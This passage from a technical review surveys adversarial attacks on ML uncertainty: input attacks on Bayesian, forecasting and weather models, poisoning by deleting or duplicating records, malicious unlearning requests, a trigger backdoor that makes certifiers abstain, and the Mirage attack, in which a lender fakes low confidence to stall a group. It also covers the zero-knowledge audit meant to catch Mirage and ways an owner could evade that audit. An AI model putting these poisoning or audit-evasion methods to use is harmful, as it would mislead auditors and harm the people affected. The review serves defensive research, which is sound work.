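If an attack moved the mean exactly to the target and left the variance unchanged, s_A² would still be four times s², and the divergence would be −0.69 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.81. The attack reached 0.82, and a larger budget did not reduce it further. It could have achieved this by moving the mean alone, as we would expect from the noise floor with about 20,000 housing records.

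The next target was a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of three neurons, trained to predict wine quality. In the scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. With ε = 0.7, the distribution attack raised the predicted probability that a wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9 and noticeably increased the variance. An agency that reserves its top category for wines above 7.5 would confidently place this wine there.

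In a related attack, the winery raised the wine's expected market value from 1.4 to 3 with ε = 0.5. Market value is exp(y²/100) minus production costs, where y is the quality score. Ignoring the costs, these values correspond to scores of about 5.8 and 10.5, but the highest score in the data is 8. A range check on the predictions would therefore catch the full attack, though not a more modest one. The inputs may be unrealistic too, because limiting the size of a perturbation does not keep the measurements physically possible. In an example with ε = 0.3, the attack lowered one measurement from 0.006 to −0.127. If the measurements run from 0 to 1, as the listed values suggest, this is below anything in the data.

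For classification, Arce and colleagues attacked a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST digits. They altered digits to make the network assign equal probability to all ten classes, and altered notMNIST letters, which the network hadn't been trained on, to make it certain of one class. Raising the entropy of predictions for digits was easier than lowering it for letters. They also simulated a system that receives an equal mix of digits and letters and answers only the inputs with the lowest entropy. The attacks sharply reduced its accuracy, whatever share of the inputs it answered.

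For a classifier, the expectation and distribution attacks are closely related, because the predictive distribution is a list of expectations, one for each class. The attacks differ mainly in how they measure the distance to the target. On digits, the distribution attack raised entropy more than the expectation attack, and on letters they performed about equally.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The experiments show that the attacks work on several kinds of Bayesian model, but we can infer little from the budgets they needed about attacks on networks with millions of parameters.

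### What the attacker needs to know

The results so far assume a white-box attacker. Arce and colleagues also ran grey-box attacks on the wine network, in which the attacker lacked some of the information. Without an attack, the expected value was 1.6 below the target of 3. The table gives the remaining error at ε = 0.5.

| What the attacker has | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| All the training data, but not the architecture | close to 0 |
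| The 7 most predictive of the 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| One third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

Keeping the architecture secret gave almost no protection. The attack with the least predictive measurements closed only about 15% of the gap, so the paper's description of it as reasonably effective seems too generous. Distribution attacks on the same network also transferred well, except when the attacker had only the least predictive measurements. At small budgets, the attacker with the seven best measurements did better than the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have chosen the same perturbation, so the white-box search did not find the best one, and these results understate what a fully informed attacker could do.

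Secrecy helped much more in the simulated linear model, where the attacker had different training data from the same source and a different prior. Small attacks on the mean worked about as well as before, but the attempt to quadruple the variance without moving the mean failed at every budget. This is probably because an attacker can estimate the coefficients from any good sample from the source, while the remaining uncertainty depends on which examples the model was trained on. A defender should not rely on this, because the variance was difficult to move even for an attacker who knew everything.

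### Share prices and electricity demand

A *probabilistic forecast* gives a distribution over future sequences, such as the next ten daily prices of a share. *Autoregressive* models build it one step at a time. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next value, draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back in to predict the following value. Generating the whole sequence thousands of times gives thousands of possible futures.

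*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu et al., 2020) presented the first attack on such forecasts. The attack can target the average of any quantity computed from the forecast sequence, including the price of an option. A call option pays out only if the share ends above a set price. If the set price equals today's price and the return is normally distributed with mean zero, the average payout as a fraction of the share price is about 0.4 times the return's standard deviation. Raising the standard deviation from 2% to 4% would double the average payout from 0.8% to 1.6% of the share price without changing the expected share price.

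The attacker needs a gradient through all the random draws. The *score-function* method leaves the sampled futures as they are and asks how a change to the input would alter the probability of each one, which gives very noisy estimates. The *reparametrisation* method writes each draw as

predicted mean + predicted standard deviation × random number

and keeps the random numbers fixed while the input changes. Each sampled future then shifts smoothly with the input and has a gradient of its own. Reparametrisation produced stronger attacks on both share prices and electricity use.

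Dang-Nhu and colleagues measure each change relative to the original value, so an ε of 0.016 means changing one price by 1.6% or 100 prices by 0.16% each. On historical prices from the S&P 500 share index, changes of this size were enough to make a trading strategy lose money. A real attack would be harder, because the experiment altered past prices without affecting later ones, whereas trading to move a price costs money and other traders react.

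For electricity use, the attack lowered the forecast for the 18th hour of the next day by at least 20% in 70% of the test sequences at ε = 1. That budget, spread evenly over the 168 hourly readings in the input, changes each one by 7.7%. The altered forecasts often stayed close to the originals for the first few hours and dropped below them later, so comparing the early hours with actual use would not expose the attack in time.

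Later attacks need less access to the data. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) introduces sparse, indirect attacks, which distort the forecast for one series by changing a few related ones. But *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input. Successive forecasts use mostly the same readings, so these attacks might require an attacker to report two different values for the same hour.

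Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six large pretrained forecasting models. Each attack's target was the model's own forecast, scaled, flipped or with a drift added. Changing the overall shape of a forecast was easier than changing a few chosen steps, and the most recent readings had the most influence. White-box PGD attacks made the errors of Google's TimesFM up to about 50 times as large, while black-box attacks made them at most about five times as large. The budgets were generous, allowing the attacker to change each chosen reading by 0.25 to 1 standard deviations.

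These studies cover spread much less than point forecasts. Zhang and colleagues mainly report point error, even though some of their models output distributions. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) propose a better measure in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. It is 6.4 m for the stopping distances on the dry road and on wet leaves, even though their means are identical. But the experiments by Yoon, Park and colleagues also measure only point forecasts. There is a similar gap in the theory. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) bounds how far an attacker can move the mean of a regression, but not the variance.

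### Weather forecasts

Google's GenCast forecasts the weather by starting from random noise and refining it step by step into a possible future state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives different futures, and forecasters measure uncertainty by the spread of this ensemble. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) looked for perturbations that work whatever the starting noise. Running the attack through all 40 refinement steps would take too much computation, so they approximated the process with two steps at randomly chosen noise levels.

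They attacked two-day forecasts for 100 large cities, increasing the noise in the input by at most 0.25%. They estimate that someone controlling one weather satellite could add more noise than this. At the 0.25% limit, the attack added on average 30.7 m/s to the forecast wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to 12 hours of rainfall. In a test on Hurricane Katrina, it moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. A statistical test given the exact level of natural noise detected about 3% of the smallest attacks that produced a false wind or temperature extreme, and 0.2% of those that produced a false rainfall extreme.

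The attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for many weather models. Imgrund and colleagues altered the gridded data that the model receives. A real attacker would have to alter the raw satellite measurements in a way that survives the processing into gridded data.

Their figures are medians over an ensemble of five forecasts, so at least three of the five must have shifted by that much. A forecaster who treats agreement between the forecasts as a sign of reliability could trust a fabricated storm. But the median does not show whether the spread grew or shrank. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) lists widening the uncertainty in a hurricane's path among its attack goals. That could be harmful even if the most likely path stayed correct, because officials would have to evacuate a larger area or wait for a clearer forecast.

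## How can uncertainty be corrupted through the training data or by the model's owner?

The attacks described so far alter an input after training. An attacker who can change the training data can corrupt the model itself. The model's owner has even more power, because they decide how to train it and what to report.

### Deleting and duplicating training records

Someone who maintains a database can delete or copy records without inventing any. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero give each record i a whole-number weight wᵢ. The weight is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 2 or more if the attacker duplicates it. Bayes' rule then gives the poisoned posterior:

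π_w(θ) ∝ p(θ) · Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The attacker picks a target posterior π_A and solves

minimise KL(π_A ‖ π_w) subject to Σ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and wᵢ ≤ L

B is the largest number of changes the attacker dares to make, and L is the largest number of times any record may appear.

To find the best changes, the attacker computes a gradient for each record, which is the record's average log-likelihood under the poisoned posterior minus its average under the target posterior. The attacker deletes records with a positive gradient and duplicates those with a negative one. Estimating both averages requires only samples, so the attack works on any model whose posterior the attacker can sample.

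One test used the prices of 404 houses in the Boston area. The attacker wanted to make the number of rooms appear to have little effect on price in a Bayesian linear regression. Changing 30 records, about 7% of the data, lowered the coefficient for rooms from 3.2 to 0.8 and left most other coefficients almost unchanged. The attack mainly deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

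The second data set comes from a trial of microcredit among 16,560 businesses in Mexico. On the original data, the estimated effect on profits has a posterior mean of −4.71 and a standard deviation of 6.02. After 20 changes (0.12% of the records), the mean is 6.28 and the standard deviation is 3.22. The 95% credible interval then runs from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker would probably conclude that microcredit raises profits. The attack would not have achieved this without reducing the standard deviation, because with the original one the interval would run from about −5.5 to 18.1 and include zero. The standard deviation probably fell because deleting extreme profit figures lowers the model's estimate of the noise.

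Carreau and colleagues also attacked uncertainty directly, using 100 simulated points on a noisy straight line. They needed 25 changes to the data to double the posterior standard deviation of the slope, from 0.048 to about 0.096. The posterior variance of the slope is roughly the noise variance divided by Σ wᵢxᵢ², so the attack mostly deleted points far from the centre. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the outermost quarter of the points contributes about 72% of that sum, and deleting only those points raises the standard deviation 1.9-fold. Lowering the uncertainty was harder, as 35 or more changes reduced the standard deviation by only about a quarter and also moved the mean.

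As in the earlier regression example, the change matters mainly far from the centre of the data. With this simulation's noise standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction's standard deviation rises from about 0.69 to 1.08 at x = 10 but hardly changes at x = 1.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's prior. On the Boston data, attacks computed with the wrong prior moved the coefficient about as far as those computed with the right one. A strong prior helps the defender. One centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.01 kept the coefficient at 1.4 to 1.6 under attack, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for a vague prior. But it would also pull the estimate away from 1 if genuine data showed that the coefficient was really 1. Removing duplicates is not a sufficient defence either, because real data sets contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can use deletions alone. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025)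 computes a guaranteed upper limit on the damage that poisoning can do, though the limit may be much higher than the real damage.

All of these victims are small models with interpretable coefficients. For deep networks, the evidence comes from a different kind of deletion.

### Malicious deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data. *Machine unlearning* removes the influence of that data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Someone who contributed data can therefore change the model by choosing which records to withdraw.

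Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, study an attacker who poses as an ordinary data provider. The attacker picks target inputs and looks for training records whose removal changes the model's confidence on those inputs but not the labels it predicts. To make the model under-confident, the attacker minimises the gap between its two highest probabilities for each target. A second term in the objective makes the targets' probabilities resemble those of inputs with many close neighbours in the data. The model tends to be under-confident on such inputs anyway, so the targets attract less attention.

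Qian and colleagues estimate how deleting each record would move the model's parameters, then choose deletions that together move them in the direction the attacker wants. This avoids running the unlearning procedure for every combination of records.

The table shows the expected calibration error before and after an attack that combines over- and under-confidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
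|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.204 | 0.431 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 0.287 | 0.204 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0.363 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.293 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.282 |

*Isotonic regression* corrects confidence scores with an increasing step function fitted to held-out data. This method and temperature scaling limited the damage but did not prevent it. Deleting random records changed these errors by at most 0.01, so the harm comes from which records are deleted.

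The attacker in these experiments is powerful because, for each target, it could choose among the most similar training images, which a single customer would rarely own. Qian and colleagues also do not say how many deletions the attack needs, which matters because a company would notice thousands of coordinated requests more easily than ten.

The same deletion requests also worked on models with other architectures and other unlearning methods, including SISA, which splits the training data into parts and retrains the model components that used the deleted records. Better unlearning would not solve the problem, since even a perfectly retrained model loses what it learned from the deleted records. The company may also have no legal right to refuse the requests. It could compare the model's confidence on a fixed set of test inputs before and after each batch of deletions, but this would reveal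 the attack only if the set included inputs like the targets.

### Poisoning a classifier so that it abstains

Some systems abstain when they cannot prove that a prediction is robust, rather than when uncertainty is high. They use a *certifier*, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget ε could change the predicted label. For all such perturbations, it computes a lower bound on the logit of the predicted class and an upper bound on every other logit. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, the system returns the predicted label. Otherwise, it uses a fallback, such as a human operator.

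Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) poison the training data so that an attacker can make the certifier fail, in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. They add 1% extra training images, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. This plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The network cannot learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its logits for them are usually close together and the certifier cannot prove that the prediction is robust. Once the system is in use, the attacker only has to add the square to an image to cause this failure.

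In the table, provable training means training that directly optimises the certifier's limits. The accuracy figures are averages over networks trained for several budgets.

| Test | Certified, no trigger | Certified, trigger | Accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, ε = 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% | 29.3% |
| Traffic signs, provable training, ε = 0.01 | 73.5% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
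| Digits, provable training, ε = 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 8.8% |
| Digits, attacker trains the network, ε = 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned networks were within one percentage point of the accuracy of unpoisoned ones, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. The 15.6% in the first row is uncertain because Lorenz and colleagues report 3.5% from another experiment with the same settings.

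In the last row, the attacker is a supplier who trains the network with an added loss that makes the certifier fail on triggered images. The network still labels these images correctly, but its predictions on them are no longer guaranteed.

The third row may be the most dangerous result, although Lorenz and colleagues treat it as an exception where the attack mostly fails. The system certifies nearly every triggered image, but its accuracy of 8.8% is no better than guessing among ten classes. Most of these images would get a wrong answer with a valid guarantee instead of going to the fallback. The guarantee is only that small perturbations won't change the answer, not that the answer is right.

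For the other networks, the harm depends on the fallback. The average cost per input is

cost of the model + abstention rate × cost of the fallback

If a human check costs 1,000 times as much as a prediction, an unpoisoned network costs an average of 118 units per image on the first row's digits with the square, because it abstains on 11.7% of them. The poisoned network abstains on 84.4%, which raises the average to 845 units. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that checks uploads for malware. An attacker could put the trigger in a widely used piece of code, and the staff who review uncertain cases would soon be overwhelmed.

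Existing defences did little against the backdoor. Removing the least active 75% of neurons in one layer raised the share of triggered images that were certified to only 38%, compared with 91% of normal images. Two detectors missed the backdoor because they look for signs of a trigger that pushes images towards one particular class, and this backdoor has no such class.

### Mirage: the owner as attacker

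Suppose a lender wants to avoid lending to a certain group, but open refusals would attract a regulator's attention. It can instead call these applicants "uncertain" and send them to a review so slow and demanding that many give up. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show how to train a model to label applicants this way, an attack they call *Mirage*.

The lender first trains and calibrates an ordinary model. It then continues training with log loss everywhere except in a chosen region of inputs. Inside the region, it minimises the KL divergence between the model's prediction and this target distribution:

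t(right label) = b + (1 − b)/C

t(each other label) = (1 − b)/C

C is the number of classes and b is the extra probability given to the right label. For three classes and b = 0.15, the right label gets 0.15 + 0.85/3 = 43.3%, and the other two get 28.3% each. The entropy is 1.55 bits, about the same as for the foggy image in the first section, but the right label is still the most probable. With b = 0, all labels get the same probability, so training no longer favors the right one. In one test, this reduced accuracy inside the region from 92% to 6%.

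Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack on five data sets:

- **Simulated points** in three classes, with the region a small rectangle inside one class.
- **CIFAR-100**, sorted into 20 broad classes, with images of willow trees as the region.
- **UTKFace**, where the model estimates people's ages from photographs, with white men as the region.
- **Credit**, where the model predicts whether borrowers will repay. The region is people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home-improvement loan.
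- **Adult**, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, with married people in professional jobs as the region.

The next table gives accuracy before and after the attack. The accuracies outside the region follow from the overall figures and the region's size. Target confidence is the attacker's intended probability for the correct label inside the region. Overlap compares the confidence scores inside and outside the region after the attack. It is 0 if the two sets of scores are completely separate and 1 if they have the same distribution.

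| Data set | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Target confidence inside | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 100% → 100% | 97.5% → 97.4% | 43% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.0% → 92.2% | 83.9% → 83.8% | 19% | 0.05 |
| UTKFace | 61.7% → 61.8% | 55.5% → 55.6% | 22% | 0.11 |
| Credit | 93.6% → 93.7% | 91.7% → 91.7% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Adult | 76.3% → 76.3% | 85.8% → 85.7% | 55% | 0.19 |

On the Credit dataset, the model is more accurate for the targeted applicants than for everyone else, but its confidence for them is close to 60%. A lender that automates decisions only when confidence is above 70% would send most of them to review.

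Mirage also works for numerical predictions. In a simulation, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model to report a standard deviation of about 2 in a region where the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

### Confidential Guardian

A regulator could ask the lender to publish the model, but companies usually refuse because the model is valuable. The regulator could also ask for predictions on test cases, but a dishonest lender could make up the confidence scores. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids both problems. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a hidden value has some property without revealing anything else about the value.

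Proving that a model computed its answers correctly is not enough. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can add neurons to any standard network that change its logits inside a chosen region and nowhere else. The altered network would compute its low confidence quite correctly. Their audit, Confidential Guardian, therefore also checks whether the confidence matches the accuracy:

1. The company commits to its model, which means that it cannot change the parameters later without the auditor noticing.
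2. For each example in the auditor's reference data, the company proves that the committed model produced the stated probabilities.
3. The protocol computes the gap in each confidence bin, as for the expected calibration error, all inside the proof.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a public limit.

This test reveals Mirage, because a group with 60% confidence and 94% accuracy is badly miscalibrated. The last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin that contains the target confidence.

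| Data set | Calibration error, no attack | Calibration error, Mirage | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an overall error of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the attacked Credit and Adult models would pass. Their errors in single bins are much larger, so it helps to check each bin too. The limit for each bin should be looser, because in a bin of 50 examples with 50% confidence, an unattacked model's accuracy typically differs from its confidence by 0.07 through chance alone.

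Mirage can probably be made harder to detect than the CIFAR-100 result suggests. Willows are 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of inputs can raise the overall calibration error by at most 0.02. The reported rise is 0.116, so unless the audit used a different mix of images, the extra training must also have disturbed the model's confidence on other images, which a more careful attacker could avoid.

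The attacker can also weaken the attack to make it harder to detect. On Credit, raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the target confidence from 60% to 75% and reduces the gap in the targeted bin from 0.11 to 0.07. The overlap rises from 0.12 to 0.28, so the lender can't separate the group as cleanly. But 75% might still be low enough for a lender with an 80% threshold.

Even a clear failure does not prove bad intent, because models also become miscalibrated for innocent reasons. Rabanser and colleagues say that such a failure should lead to further investigation.

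### What the audit costs

Rabanser and colleagues measured the computing resources needed per reference example on a laptop, but estimated them for the two image data sets. Multiplying by the number of reference examples gives the total for a full audit.

| Data set | Reference examples | Time per example | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 420 | 0.033 s | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
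| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 s | 18 days | 6,000 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | under 333 s | up to 39 days | up to 12,700 GB |

Auditing a lender's tabular model takes little computation. For image and language models, the auditor would have to use fewer examples or many computers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an existing method took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, so 1,000 runs would take four and a half days. The paper's own protocol commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and verifies it in 12, but it relies on assumptions about how the internal activations of different models differ rather than on cryptographic assumptions.

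### How a dishonest owner could still pass

The audit can find miscalibration only where the auditor has data. Mirage became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted region from the reference data. Even with the whole region missing, the models looked slightly under-confident, probably because the attack also affected nearby inputs.

For Credit, about 194 of the 9,000 reference examples are in the region. If they all fall in the targeted bin and the other examples there are well calibrated, they make up about a third of the bin. An auditor whose data lacked 90% of them would then measure a gap of about 0.02, which an honestly trained model could easily have, instead of 0.11.

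Calibration errors within a bin can also cancel, even if the reference data are complete. Suppose a bin contains 100 targeted applicants, for whom the model has 60% confidence and 94% accuracy. The lender could add 340 other applicants to the bin by raising the model's confidence to 60% on cases where its accuracy is only 50%. The accuracy of the whole bin is then (94 + 170)/440 = 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Measuring calibration separately for each group would expose this, but only if the auditor guessed which group to check.

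The choice of reference data matters for the same reason. The protocol also works with data that the company supplies and keeps hidden, which costs the auditor less but requires trusting the company to choose representative examples. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which reviews similar proofs of fairness, warns that a company can forge the data if it chooses them. If the auditor supplies the data, the company should commit to its model before seeing them, or it could train the model to be well calibrated on just those examples. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes another safeguard, for fairness audits, in which the company has to label a large set of examples without knowing which ones the auditor will use. To hide unfairness, the company would have to falsify many more answers.

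Finally, a company could commit to an honest model for the audit and use a different one for its customers. To prevent this, the auditor also has to check answers that customers received. OATH, one of the fairness audits that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reviews, does this by giving the auditor cryptographic commitments to customers' queries and the model's predictions. The auditor can later have the company prove that these predictions came from the certified model.

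## Do conformal guarantees survive an attack?

Split conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of its prediction sets only if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples. An attacker who alters only the new inputs breaks this condition, and coverage can fall far below the target.

### How an attack breaks the guarantee

In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the 80% coverage guarantee held because the true label's score was equally likely to have any rank. An attack that raises this score also raises its rank, so the guarantee no longer holds.

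The threshold in that example was a score of 0.70, so a label needed a probability of at least 30%. Suppose the object in the foggy image is really a cyclist, and an attacker moves eight percentage points from "cyclist" to "road sign".

| Label | Probability before | Score before | Probability after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 40% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.60 |
| cyclist (true) | 35% | 0.65 | 27% | 0.73 |
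| road sign | 25% | 0.75 | 33% | 0.67 |

The attack changes the prediction set from {pedestrian, cyclist} to {pedestrian, road sign}, removing the true label, "cyclist". The set still has two labels, and "pedestrian" is still the most probable, so nothing in the output reveals the error.

If an attacker could raise every true label's score by 0.30, the prediction sets would include a true label only if it originally scored 0.40 or less. Six of the nine calibration scores are that low, which suggests that coverage would fall from 80% to about two-thirds. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that coverage falls drastically even when the perturbation is too small to see.

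### Attacks on set size

An attacker can also make the prediction sets too large to be useful. In a ten-class problem, a set of all ten labels always contains the true label, so its coverage is perfect, but it gives a doctor or a car's planner no information about which label is correct.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose called OPSA, short for "Optimal Size Attack". The attacker doesn't know the threshold, because it depends on the defender's target coverage. OPSA therefore uses the true label's logit in its place and maximises a smooth count of the labels that do about as well or better:

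soft set size = Σ σ((z(k) − z(y))/T), summed over the classes k

Here z(k) is the logit of class k, y is the true label, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A smaller T brings the sum closer to an exact count. If the attack pushes the true label to sixth place, any set that contains it must have at least six labels. OPSA follows the gradient of this count and uses projection to stay within the budget, as PGD does, so the attacker needs the true label and access to the model.

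Bao and colleagues tested OPSA on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target and ε = 8/255. The table shows the average number of labels per prediction set, out of ten, for networks trained with different adversarial methods. TRADES and MART are established methods, and OPSA-AT trains on OPSA's own perturbations.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
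| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

OPSA enlarges prediction sets only slightly more than PGD does, so an ordinary attack on the label already causes most of the increase. The OPSA-AT network had the smallest sets on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no advantage over TRADES under OPSA (32.1 labels against 32.3 for TRADES), and it did slightly worse than TRADES under PGD.

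Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout because Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and test images, which kept the two exchangeable. A real attacker usually can't reach the calibration images. A threshold calibrated on clean images would be stricter, so the prediction sets would be smaller and more of them would miss the true label.

### Allowing for the worst score

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by assuming that an attacker may have altered every input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. For each label, the system computes a lower bound on the score over all inputs within ε of the one it received, and includes the label in the prediction set if this bound is at most the threshold.

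The original image is one of the inputs within ε of the attacked image, so the bound cannot exceed the original score. The robust set for the attacked image therefore contains every label in the ordinary set for the original image, and its coverage is at least as high. This holds for every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change a score by more than 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from every score to allow for this has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, so a label needs a probability of only 20%. The attacked image gets all three labels, including "cyclist". The foggy image would get all three even without an attack, because the system cannot detect which images an attacker has altered and must adjust the scores for all of them. The clear image still gets {pedestrian}. If scores could change by 0.30,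 the threshold would reach 1 and every image would get every label.

Another option is to keep the small, ordinary prediction sets and calculate how far an attack could lower their coverage. Massena and colleagues found that a 2022 guarantee of this kind, by Gendler and colleagues, was wrong because its proof treated a number computed from the calibration data as fixed. Massena's version uses a separate set of examples. If the prediction sets for 80% of 5,000 such examples still contain the true label under the worst perturbation, the method guarantees coverage of about 77%, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the guarantee is wrong.

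### Randomised smoothing

One way to bound the scores is *randomised smoothing*, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their scores. Shifting an image slightly hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the average can't change much, whatever the network does. In Gendler and colleagues' method, which started this line of work, the bound is

Φ⁻¹(average score) − ε/σ

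Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ε is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If the average score is 0.75, ε is 0.25 and σ is 0.5, the bound is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. Φ(0.17) is 0.57, so the original image's average score was at least 0.57. More noise tightens the bound but makes the image harder to classify.

Computing the exact average would require infinitely many copies. Gendler and colleagues did not correct for the error in estimating it. Later methods corrected for it, but the first of them needed about 10,000 copies per image to give reasonably small sets. BinCP, a 2025 method, reduced this to about 200 by using a quantile of the scores instead of their average.

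Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one noisy copy. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then run the ordinary procedure. All the images get the same kind of noise, so they remain exchangeable until someone attacks. The researchers then bound the coverage itself instead of the individual scores. If coverage without an attack is β, coverage under attack is at least

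Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ)

With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, 90% coverage could fall to 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the engineer sets the target at 96.3%, which the formula reduces to 90%. The formula gives a separate bound for each image. Because it is convex, the average of these bounds is at least as high as the bound computed from the average coverage.

The next table shows the results of the one-copy method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a guaranteed coverage of 90%.

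| Budget ε | Average set size | Sets with at most 5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% |

These budgets are very small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by about a sixth of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual attack budget lets each value change by up to 8 steps, which allows a length of about 12.

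On CIFAR-10, the method returned all ten labels at ε = 0.75. The attack was only part of the reason, because the adjusted target of 99.7% requires about 370 calibration images and the researchers used about 205. BinCP with 200 copies returned about 5.4 labels at the same ε.

The advantage of a single copy is speed. For 1,000 ImageNet images, a pipeline that removes noise with one large model and classifies with another took 33 seconds with one copy and 71 minutes with 128. The prediction sets from one copy were similar in size to those BinCP produces with 64 to 128 copies.

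However, the guarantee under attack holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the system has to draw fresh noise after receiving the image. The same image can also get a noticeably different prediction set each time, which could be awkward in a hospital.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also extended the method to *conformal risk control*, which limits an average loss instead of the rate of missed labels. In street scenes, they marked every pixel that might belong to a pedestrian, aiming to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the image, but the ordinary method marked 19% of it, and the robust method marked 25% even at ε = 0.06. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) extends the single-copy idea from prediction sets to other robustness certificates.

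### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Massena and colleagues avoid noise altogether by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A network f is *L-Lipschitz* if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary deep network is intractable, and quick estimates are usually far too high. The researchers therefore constrain the weights during training so that L is 1. Their score is 1 minus a sigmoid of the label's logit, divided by a temperature T. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a perturbation of length ε changes the score by at most ε/(4T). With ε = 0.02 and T = 0.05, that is 0.10, as in the example above.

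The bound takes almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, Massena and colleagues compared their method with CAS, a smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024). The table also includes the one-copy method. The experiments used different networks, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Noisy copies | Budget ε | Average set size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
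| Lipschitz-bounded network | 0 | 0.02 | 111 | 0.012 s |
| CAS | 1,024 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 7.9 s |
| One noisy copy | 1 | 0.06 | 14 | 0.0002 s |

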